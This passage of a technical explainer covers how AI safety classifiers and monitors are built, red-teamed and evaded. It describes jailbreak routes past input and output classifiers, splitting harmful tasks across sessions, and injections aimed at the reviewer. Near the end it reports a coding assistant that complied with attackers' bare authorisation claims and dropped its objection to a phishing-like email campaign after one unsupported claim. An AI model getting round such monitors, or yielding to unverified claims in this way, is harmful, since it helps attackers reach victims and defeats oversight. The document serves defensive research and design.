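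Three reviewers that read only the proposed action caught none of the 24 traps. A fourth, which also read the current state of the system, caught all 24 and blocked none of the 24 correct responses. Choi and Kwon acknowledge that this is a best case, because the fourth reviewer received exactly the information that made the action harmful. The test set is also very small and handmade, and it includes no attempts to fool the reviewer. Still, reading the action more carefully would not have helped the other three, because the safe and harmful versions of each scenario used the same action.

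### Stopping an answer partway

Most chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it. A reviewer that waits for the full answer may therefore reach its verdict after the user has seen the harmful part, as *HaloGuard 2.0* notes. The developer could hold back the whole answer until the reviewer has finished, but then every user waits. A streaming reviewer instead scores the unfinished answer as it grows, and the software stops the answer when the score passes the threshold.

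Streaming reviewers differ in how often they check the answer. The open reviewer in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) judges the prompt, then every token of the answer. *SentGuard* (2026) checks at the end of each sentence instead. According to the paper, checking every token takes one reviewer call per token and often means judging a fragment, while checking only the finished answer gives full context but comes too late to stop anything.

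A streaming reviewer has to judge an answer without its ending, however often it checks. According to *FreoStream* (2026), such reviewers often block harmless answers on sensitive subjects and become less reliable against jailbreaks. Still, the opening of an answer contains a lot of evidence. When Mishra and colleagues showed their five reviewers only the first 30% of each answer, the reviewers reached about 85% to 95% of their full performance on a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are right. Four of the five got most of the benefit of reading the answer from its first 10%.

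Nobody had designed the answers behind those figures to mislead a streaming reviewer, but an attacker who knows about the checks could ask for a long harmless opening. Mishra and colleagues also scored the answers at fixed points instead of running a working monitor, so they can't say how much harmful text would have reached users before the monitor stopped an answer. They suggest holding back the first part of each answer until the first check, and continuing to block requests on the most dangerous subjects based on the prompt alone.

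### Anthropic's first design: two separate readers

Anthropic has published tests of two reviewer designs that differ mainly in what they read. Both are called Constitutional Classifiers, after the constitution, which gives a reviewer plain-language rules for what is allowed.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first design, which had two reviewers. An input classifier read the whole prompt before the chat model answered. An output classifier read only the answer, and at each token it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful:

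$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:T'}), \qquad T' \le T.$$

Here $t_{1:T'}$ is the first $T'$ tokens of an answer that will be $T$ tokens long, and $y = 1$ means that the complete answer is harmful. If the estimate passed the threshold, the software stopped the answer. Since the output classifier never read the prompt, the input classifier also had to block prompts that set up a code or otherwise called for an answer that made no sense without the prompt.

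Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attempt. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten, even though an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

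Anthropic traced one seemingly successful report to a software error. The output classifier had flagged the answer, but the code that should have stopped it let up to 128 more tokens reach participants.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which ruled it out as a product. The refusal and computation figures usually quoted with the 3,000 hours come from a later version, with rules about chemical weapons, so the two sets of results describe different systems. The later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and increased computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

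In a public demonstration in February 2025, participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to break a system of this kind. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The attackers' work was easier than it would be in real life because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout and automatically told participants whether an answer was detailed enough.

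Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each classifier contributed, using a sample of prompts from the prototype's red teaming. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a chat model with safety training alone, 2% of the time with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. So the input classifier recognised most of the successful attacks from the prompt, and the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the rest. The 14% rate was low partly because participants had reworded many questions until they no longer asked for anything very harmful. The comparison has no figure for the output classifier alone, so it doesn't show which classifier to keep for a builder who can run only one.

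In further testing, Anthropic found that attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering a request through harmless material, and past the output classifier by having the chat model disguise its answer.

### The second design: one reader for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the two readers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that produced it. It first assesses the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. While the chat model writes, the exchange classifier reads the new tokens in batches, with the prompt still in its context. If the prompt sets up a code, the classifier therefore has the key. A request scattered across the prompt also tends to become recognisable once the chat model starts reassembling it. The change needed no special training, because the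 existing input classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues had red teamers attack both designs with eight target questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
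|---|---|---|
| Chat model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each design refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, so the exchange classifier didn't do better just by refusing more. It cost about 50% more to run.

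The comparison has several weak points. The two designs guarded different chat models, though Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because in the earlier work the classifiers determined most of a system's robustness. The small counts are a bigger concern. At the old design's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four serious vulnerabilities. The red teamers found two, and the difference could easily be luck. The 100 hours is how long one attack took to discover, as reported by the person who found it. The old output classifier was also a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so part of the improvement may come from using a more capable model rather than from showing it the prompt.

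The prompt should help, because the attacks on the old design depended on keeping the two readers apart, but we can't tell from these numbers how much.

Anthropic's production version still reviews the whole exchange, but first runs a check that takes little compute. Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts against it over an estimated 1,736 hours while it was protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one serious vulnerability, but no attack that drew out answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. That result depends on who is attacking. Participants in the bounty programme had also found no such attack on an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced what it believes is the first automated attack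 to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Disguising a request and its answer also makes the task harder for the chat model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, on which guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% when it answered normally, 32.3% under one evasion method and 49% under another. The first method therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

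This loss of ability gives some protection against novices, who can't tell which answers are wrong and need every step of a long procedure to be right. But the size of the loss depends on the jailbreak method, which the attacker chooses. Anthropic calls this variation concerning because it suggests that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested attacks against the exchange classifier that Anthropic had deployed for biology. Among the attacks that often got through, the model's loss of ability ranged from under 5% to about a third. The two methods in the earlier test didn't use disguises that only make sense alongside the question, so their scores are weak evidence of how much ability the model loses when an attack gets past a reviewer that reads both question and answer. A builder can treat any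 loss as a bonus but shouldn't rely on it.

### Earlier messages in the conversation

An exchange classifier can also use the earlier messages in a conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much these messages help, using about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. In one group, the user split a harmful task into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests within a single conversation.

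Each reviewer was allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. Under that limit, a reviewer that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful ones. A second reviewer, which also read the conversation so far but still judged the agent's current action, caught 94%. A third, which judged the purpose of all the tasks combined, caught 96%.

That third version failed on another group of transcripts, in which the agent read an email or other material containing a prompt injection. It scored a harmful transcript above a harmless one only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The harmless transcripts contained the same injections and differed only in that the agent ignored them. The reviewer that judged the agent's action caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts in this group. Giving a reviewer more text can therefore make it less accurate if its instructions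 don't specify which part to judge.

Reading everything also led reviewers to flag too early. On the split-up tasks, the action-judging reviewer's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the task's completion in only 43% of cases. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often during harmless preparatory work. Reviewers of this kind also flagged many conversations in which the agent went on to refuse. One model wrote all the transcripts, and none was an attempt to fool the reviewer, so recall would probably be lower against real attackers.

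### Work spread over several sessions

Even a reviewer that reads a whole conversation has no information from the user's earlier ones. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much this helps attackers by testing nine models on two harmful projects, one involving phishing and one an incendiary weapon. An attack counted as successful if it obtained at least half of the items on a checklist. On average, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole project was in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation and 37.4% when each part had its own session. The results varied widely, and for two of the models splitting the work made no meaningful difference.

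They then tested ways of detecting such projects. When a reviewer judged each session separately, 96.2% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks.

Isak and Dressman's alternative, Magnet, keeps a running list for each user. Experts first break down each kind of attack into the components it requires. After session $j$, a model reads the chat model's answers, ignores what the user said about them, and produces a row of ones and zeros, $v_j$, marking which components the answers supplied. The user's list $V$ combines all the rows:

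$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n.$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so a component counts if any session supplied it. If an attack has five components, a user who gets the first in March and the third and fourth in April has three of the five, regardless of how many harmless sessions come in between. Magnet flags the user once the list covers a chosen share of the components. It caught 75% of the attacks, and about 95% of its flags were right.

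The method works only for attacks that the experts have broken down in advance, and the tests assumed one account per attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring across sessions depends on how well the service can link a user's accounts.

Reviewing many requests together also requires the developer to keep the conversations. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models, the Claude Fable and Mythos series, including for business customers that previously had an agreement to store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt until one works.

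Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found these terms hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, so a reviewer has no stored conversations to compare.

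## Writing the reviewer's policy and building the model

A reviewer needs rules for judging the text it reads. "Don't help with cyberattacks" is a sensible aim but a poor rule, because people who defend computer systems need much of the same help as people who attack them. A constitution turns such an aim into written categories of allowed and forbidden content. The builder can give those categories to a model as instructions or use them to produce training examples.

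### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Anthropic has published the categories that the cybersecurity classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5 should distinguish. Much of cybersecurity is dual use, meaning the same knowledge or task can serve legitimate and harmful ends.

| Category | Examples | Reason for the boundary | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block |
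| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins); writing code that exploits a flaw | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates real attacks | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Use tends towards defence | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; installing security patches | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

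Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as those for evading security software. It prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission, and a reviewer can't establish either from the conversation. Anthropic therefore expects to block these requests until it has better ways of limiting access to known users.

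Vulnerability finding can be high or low risk. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, so that somebody fixes them. It wants requests blocked when they involve flaws those models can't find. This policy is reasonable but hard to apply, because the risk level depends on facts outside the request's text. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests should move from high to low risk even though their wording is the same. The reviewer also has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

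Other boundaries depend on what the user wants done with the same material. Analyzing how malware works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited, so a rule against the topic of malware would wrongly block the analysis.

Anthropic still blocks many low-risk, probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that fewer high-risk ones get through. It also lists subjects that these classifiers should ignore, such as cheating in games and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers cover some of those subjects.

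### Why a constitution lists harmless things

Sharma and colleagues printed Anthropic's constitution for chemical weapons in full. It has a harmful half and a harmless half. The harmful half covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and getting around the controls on them.

The harmless part is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and soap, and everyday tasks, such as making a sandwich. Some entries share words with the harmful part but use them differently, such as purifying natural gas or developing release systems for a computer program. The harmless part also includes counterfeiting and ransomware, because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons.

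Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless half. Both versions also trained on a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Adding the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help catch harmful requests because they allow a lower blocking threshold. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions high scores needs a high threshold to avoid blocking them, and a high threshold lets more jailbreaks through.

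The builder can also use the list to correct mistakes. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found which harmless subjects a classifier tended to block, added those subjects to the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives.

### From constitution to classifier

Sharma and colleagues turned the constitution into a classifier in five steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes prompts for every category in the constitution. It then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary chat model would refuse to write many of these examples.
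2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in anyway.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them, changing the system prompt and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
4. The builders add harmless text from other sources, including queries that Sharma and colleagues obtained from a contractor.
5. They fine-tune a language model on the result, which means training an existing model further on one task.

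Nobody has to collect thousands of real attacks, and a new threat needs only new categories and another round of generation and training.

More training data doesn't always help. For the prototype, a model also invented new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks, which improved the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues dropped these examples from the later version because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden categories and interfered with training. They recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards.

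Classifiers built on a base model did better than those built on a model with safety training. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because safety training teaches a model a different definition of harm. A model that has learned to treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn this before it can apply a narrower rule about chemical weapons.

The output classifier needs a special training method because it scores an answer at every token. Let $\sigma(z_t)$ be its score after $t$ tokens. Once the software has stopped an answer, it can't take that back, so the highest score so far is what matters in use. But training on the highest score alone is unstable, since only one token in each answer then gives the model anything to learn from. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the current score with the highest one:

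$$p_{T'} = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Larger classifiers were more robust and made fewer mistakes on difficult harmless questions. A reviewer that doesn't understand chemistry can't reliably tell an advanced chemistry question from a dangerous one. The classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% from a graduate-level one.

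### A general model with instructions

The quickest way to build a reviewer is to give a general-purpose model the policy and ask for a verdict. The evaluator that Armstrong and colleagues tested in 2025 works this way. Its one-sentence policy covers anything that could be dangerous for a language model to answer or could be an attempt to trick it.

To get realistic attacks, the researchers made 5,000 scrambled versions of each of 159 harmful requests, 795,000 in all. Of these, 26,946 drew harmful answers from LLaMa-3-8B. The researchers tested the evaluators on a sample of these successful prompts, 1,000 of the failed ones, and 1,590 other scrambled prompts. The Claude and LLaMa evaluators each blocked at least 99.5% of the prompts in every scrambled set.

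The few misses point to a problem with the policy more than with the scrambling. One prompt asked for help finding places that break up stolen cars, and the others asked for slanted political articles, racist abuse or pornography. The policy should settle whether such text is "dangerous", but its single sentence left that to the model.

The test of harmless prompts was too small to show whether the evaluator could work in a busy product. The evaluator blocked none of the 250 prompts, but that result is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. By comparison, the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flags only 0.05% of all traffic.

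This kind of reviewer needs no training data, and a builder can change its policy in a minute. However, it needs several rounds of written reasoning for every prompt, though Armstrong and colleagues found that about 12 rounds would have been enough for the LLaMa version, instead of 25. The approach suits a prototype or a service with little traffic.

### A fine-tuned guard, with a cheaper check in front

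Fine-tuning a reviewer costs more at the start than prompting one, but less per request. Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet: one with instructions alone, one that reasoned before answering, and one with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers were based on a smaller model, yet they let through the fewest jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run. The same team wrote the training data and the test attacks, which may have helped the classifiers, although the test included kinds of attack that the team had kept out of the training data.

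Running a fine-tuned guard on every exchange still takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight reviewer checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better reviewer. The first reviewer can have a high false positive rate because its flags lead only to a second review.

In their first cascade, the cheap reviewer cost about a third as much per exchange as the better one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the better reviewer costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

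$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43,$$

and the cheap reviewer accounts for about 77% of it. Making the better reviewer more efficient would therefore have saved little.

They replaced the cheap reviewer with a probe, a small classifier that reads the chat model's internal activations instead of its text. At each token $t$, the probe calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ stands for the activations, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The chat model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's output over a run of consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't make a whole exchange look harmful.

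The probe and the fine-tuned guard also make different mistakes, so the production system combines them for the second look. The system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier that reviewed everything, and an eighth of the compute of the cascade without probes. But a probe requires access to the chat model's activations, which companies that build on another developer's closed model don't have.

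A fine-tuned guard suits a developer with heavy traffic and a policy that changes slowly, such as one on chemical weapons.

### A model that reads the policy at run time

A conventional classifier infers a policy's rules from labelled examples, so changing the rules requires retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that instead take the written policy as input along with the text to judge, reason about how the policy applies, and then classify the text.

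OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, when the distinctions are too subtle for a small classifier, when examples are scarce, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computation. To reduce that load, OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out the relevant content in areas such as biology, and has the reasoning model judge only that content.

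The policy has to suit the model that reads it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short borderline examples of each. It advises against words like "usually" and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, though the models could handle about 10,000. Giving the model several policies at once made it slightly less accurate.

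Published scores for these reviewers mostly use F1, which combines recall $R$ with the share of flags that are right, $P$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports an F1 of 82.9% for both sizes of the model on the company's 2022 moderation test, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, GPT-5 scored slightly higher. The smaller safeguard model did at least as well as the larger one on both tests, so it makes sense to try it first. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy.

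### A small encoder

An encoder is fast because it reads the whole text at once and produces scores, whereas a chat model writes its answer token by token. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The paper compares it with guards that have 7 to 27 billion.

GLiGuard's input begins with a list of tasks and possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", followed by the text to judge. A special marker precedes each label. After the encoder processes the sequence, its internal state at each marker reflects both the label and the text, and a small network turns that state into a score. One pass can therefore judge safety, sort a text into 14 categories of harm and identify 11 kinds of jailbreak. Builders can choose which of these tasks to run, but they can't simply paste in a new policy as they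 could with gpt-oss-safeguard.

On five public sets of prompts, GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger guards. It processed up to 16 times as many texts in the same time. Zaratiana and colleagues work for Fastino Labs, which makes the model. Their results support using an encoder to screen large volumes of text for familiar kinds of harm, or as the first stage of a cascade. The results don't show that the encoder could apply a rule like Anthropic's on vulnerabilities that other models can't find.

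### Whether a reviewer should reason first

Many builders now make their reviewers reason before giving a verdict, as Armstrong and Gorman did with their second evaluator. OpenAI argues that a reviewer that must give a rationale considers more of the policy and catches subtleties it would miss if it answered only yes or no. Staff can also check the reasoning when a verdict looks wrong. GuardReasoner, an open reviewer from 2025, was trained on examples that include written reasoning as well as verdicts.

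Reviewers with and without reasoning usually differ in size and training data too, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, June 2026) controls for both by training the same model twice on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, once on the reasoning and verdicts and once on the verdicts alone. With Llama 3.2 1B, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With T5, an older and smaller model, reasoning reduced it from 80.02 to 72.97, though Na attributes some of that drop to how T5 generates text.

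Na also examined whether the reasoning affected the verdict. Regenerating the reasoning several times and taking the majority verdict changed the outcome for only about 5% of inputs. A probe on the model's activations showed almost the same confidence near the start of the reasoning as at the verdict, so the verdict was apparently settled before the model wrote its reasons. Putting the reasons first therefore doesn't guarantee that they affect the verdict, and a plausible explanation in the log may not be why the reviewer flagged something.

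LeanGuard, the encoder that Na trained on the verdicts alone, reached 82.90 with roughly a hundredth of the computation. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, it detected 44.8% of harmful items, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves few useful places to put a strict threshold. The two guards are different kinds of model, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference in detection rates.

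Na allows two interpretations of the results, which could both be true. The public tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, or it may be that nobody has established that a reviewer needs reasoning. In support of the first, Na found that a single linear probe of the encoder's internal state already separated most harmful items from harmless ones, which left little for reasoning to add. Na expects reasoning to help where a policy has several steps, combines rules or requires looking something up.

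Na's models learned one fixed policy in training, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard has to apply a policy it may never have seen, so the experiment doesn't refute OpenAI's case. But OpenAI's scores don't show how much the reasoning contributes either, because OpenAI compared its model with other reasoning models. A builder with a stable policy and plenty of examples should start without reasoning and add it only if it catches more on the builder's own hard cases.

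### Scoring the text instead of the verdict

Most guards learn to predict a label, "safe" or "unsafe". They can use any feature that predicts the label, so a guard can learn to react to a phrase such as "credit card details" and ignore the rest of the sentence. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, September 2026) proposes asking instead which label better explains the text.

Their reviewer, LLaDA-Guard, uses a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. The software first tells the model that the text is unsafe, hides about 15% of its tokens and measures how much probability the model gives to the real ones. It then does the same with the label "safe". If $x_M$ is the text under review and $x_{\bar M}$ is the visible context, such as the prompt that led to an answer, the score is

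$$s = \log p(x_M \mid x_{\bar M}, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x_M \mid x_{\bar M}, \text{safe}).$$

A positive score means the words are more predictable if the text is unsafe, and the reviewer flags the text. By default, the software tries three random selections of hidden tokens for each label.

On six public datasets, LLaDA-Guard's average F1 was 84.9, about the same as the 84.8 of WildGuard, a conventional guard. Its advantage was clearer on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard passed 88% of these and WildGuard passed 77%. Llama Guard 3 passed 95%, but it did worse on the datasets that mixed harmful and harmless items.

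LLaDA-Guard's probabilities were also more accurate, differing from the actual results by 8.75 percentage points on average, compared with 13.84 for the largest Qwen3Guard. This matters to anyone setting a threshold, because a threshold's usefulness depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

Lek and colleagues also had the same trained model predict the verdict word directly, and direct prediction did worse on every dataset they report. That test favours their method, since they had trained the model to score text, not to predict verdicts. The evidence comes from fixed public datasets, so it doesn't show how the method would fare against attackers who know how it works.

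### Keeping the judged text apart from the instructions

Text under review can contain instructions aimed at the reviewer, as in the attacks on the 2022 evaluator. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, unlike a database, which can receive a command and the user's data separately. The builder can therefore only mark which part of the sequence is data.

Builders mark the text to be judged in several ways. OpenAI puts the policy in the system message and the text in the user message. Armstrong and colleagues do the same and enclose the text in angle brackets. Sharma and colleagues place the conversation between tags and repeat the question after it, so the user's words are never the last thing the reviewer reads. They also supply the first few words of the reply, so the model only has to complete the verdict.

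Software can guarantee that the user's text goes in the right place, and it can remove any imitation of a closing tag or role marker. But the model may still follow an instruction inside the tags, because models learn to observe such boundaries in training, just as they learn to follow a system prompt. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* found that training helps more than markers, so a builder should include training examples in which the judged text contains orders to the reviewer or a fake verdict, with labels that depend only on the real content.

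Even a trained reviewer will sometimes obey instructions in the text it reviews. Sharma and colleagues list prompt injection among the most successful strategies in Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration, though they don't say whether those attacks targeted the chat model or the classifiers.

The builder can also limit what a successful injection achieves. If the software accepts only a score or a yes or no from the reviewer, an attacker can gain only a wrong verdict. The software also needs a rule for replies in any other form. Armstrong and colleagues left such replies out of the count, which was harmless in their experiment. In a product, an attacker might try to cause them, so it's safer to count them as votes to block.

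Encoders and probes don't write replies, so an attacker can't get them to write a favourable one. The text under review can still cause wrong scores, because every score depends on it.

A reviewer can also fail to judge the answer separately from the prompt when there is no attack. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. A reviewer asked to judge only the answer should give the same verdict both times. With the unsafe prompts, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It rose by only 0.4 points for NemoGuard, which has separate templates for judging prompts and answers. A builder whose reviewer reads the whole exchange can run the same test to check for this fault, which will cause the reviewer to penalize the chat model for answering an unsafe prompt safely.

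## Deciding how much to trust what users say about their purpose

A user who asks a chat model to look for weaknesses in a company's servers will often give a reason, such as working on the company's security team. A stated purpose is anything users say about who they are, what they are authorised to do or why they are asking. If the statement is true, the request may be routine work, but the reviewer usually can't check it, and an attacker can make the same claim just as easily.

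### When purpose matters

For most requests, the right response doesn't depend on the user's purpose. Anyone can have a soup recipe, and Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 prohibits ransomware no matter who asks for it. Purpose matters for the dual-use requests in between. For example, a security team that finds malware on a server needs to know how it survives a restart so it can be removed for good, while a criminal could use the same information to build malware that survives. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, point out that both groups ask in the same words, because defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them.

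WDBO, an American radio station, describes a similar case in biology from a misuse report by Anthropic. A user wanted help with a grant proposal for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic said that such work could certainly lead to better vaccines and treatments, but could also make the virus more dangerous.

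A more capable reviewer still can't identify who sent the request, and the user's own explanation is often the only further evidence in the conversation.

### How much a claim changes the odds

Suppose 2% of requests for some task are malicious. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Bayes' rule gives the probability that a request is malicious, $M$, and not honest, $H$, once the reviewer has some evidence $E$:

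$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E \mid M)\,P(M) + P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}.$$

If 90% of attackers and 30% of honest users make a certain claim, the probability that someone who makes it is malicious is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.98} \approx 0.058.$$

The calculation depends only on how much more often one group makes the claim than the other, not on how convincing the claim sounds. The table applies this rule to 10,000 requests, 200 malicious and 9,800 honest.

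| Evidence | Malicious requests with it | Honest requests with it | Risk with it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim made by 30% of both groups | 60 | 2,940 | 2% | 2% |
| A claim made by 90% of attackers and 30% of honest users | 180 | 2,940 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| A checked credential held by 1% of attackers and 40% of honest users | 2 | 3,920 | 0.05% | 3.3% |

A claim that honest users and attackers make equally often doesn't change the risk that a request is malicious. If attackers make the claim three times as often, the risk rises to about 6%, so a reviewer that lowers its estimate of the risk after reading the claim is making a mistake. Such a ratio is plausible for some claims, since honest users often don't think to give a reason, while attackers who expect a refusal prepare one. Even so, 94% of the people making the claim in this example are honest. A reviewer that blocked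 everyone who made it would refuse 2,940 honest requests to stop 180 malicious ones.

The credential lowers the risk to about 0.05% because attackers rarely have one. It only works if somebody checks it outside the conversation, since any user can type in a licence number or paste in a letter of authorisation.

Attackers will also make a claim more often if it gets them answers, and drop it if it gets them refused. Honest users mostly don't know how the reviewer works, so they keep describing themselves as before. If a builder measures the ratio once and gives claims a fixed weight, that weight will therefore go out of date, probably in the attackers' favour.

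Measurements of these rates are scarce. Campbell and colleagues studied prompts from students defending computer systems in an American competition. Their published averages imply that only about 6% of the prompts mentioned the competition, the defending team or any other authorisation. None of the students was an attacker, so the study provides only one of the two rates needed for the ratio. Other honest users may also explain themselves more often than these students did.

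### Plain claims in attackers' logs

Some evidence about the other half comes from attackers' own computers, where coding assistants leave logs of the user's prompts. The Cisco Talos study of these logs mentioned earlier, published on 4 August 2026, covers assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

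The researchers found that most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. They found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. It was often enough to claim to own the target, or to call the work a capture-the-flag contest, in which people break into practice systems for points, or bug bounty research, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

In one case, a model dropped a well-argued objection because of a single claim. An operator was building a system to send bulk email to old addresses and record which ones still worked. The emails announced changes to the recipient's account at a site called Tubely. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and objected that the addresses came from unrelated sources, including BigBasket customers who had never signed up to Tubely. The operator argued that the emails were legal. The model accepted part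 of this but still objected to telling people about accounts they didn't have.

Then the operator said that Tubely had once had about 50 million users. The model concluded that the recipients were those users, that the subject lines were therefore accurate and that "the ethical question evaporates". It also explained "BigBasket" and the other names as internal labels for batches of data, though the operator hadn't said this and had described them elsewhere in the logs as separate audiences.

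The claim was relevant because emailing your own former users is different from emailing strangers. The mistake was letting an unsupported statement outweigh evidence already in the conversation. Although a reviewer can't verify that a site once had 50 million users, it can detect that the claim conflicts with what the user said earlier.

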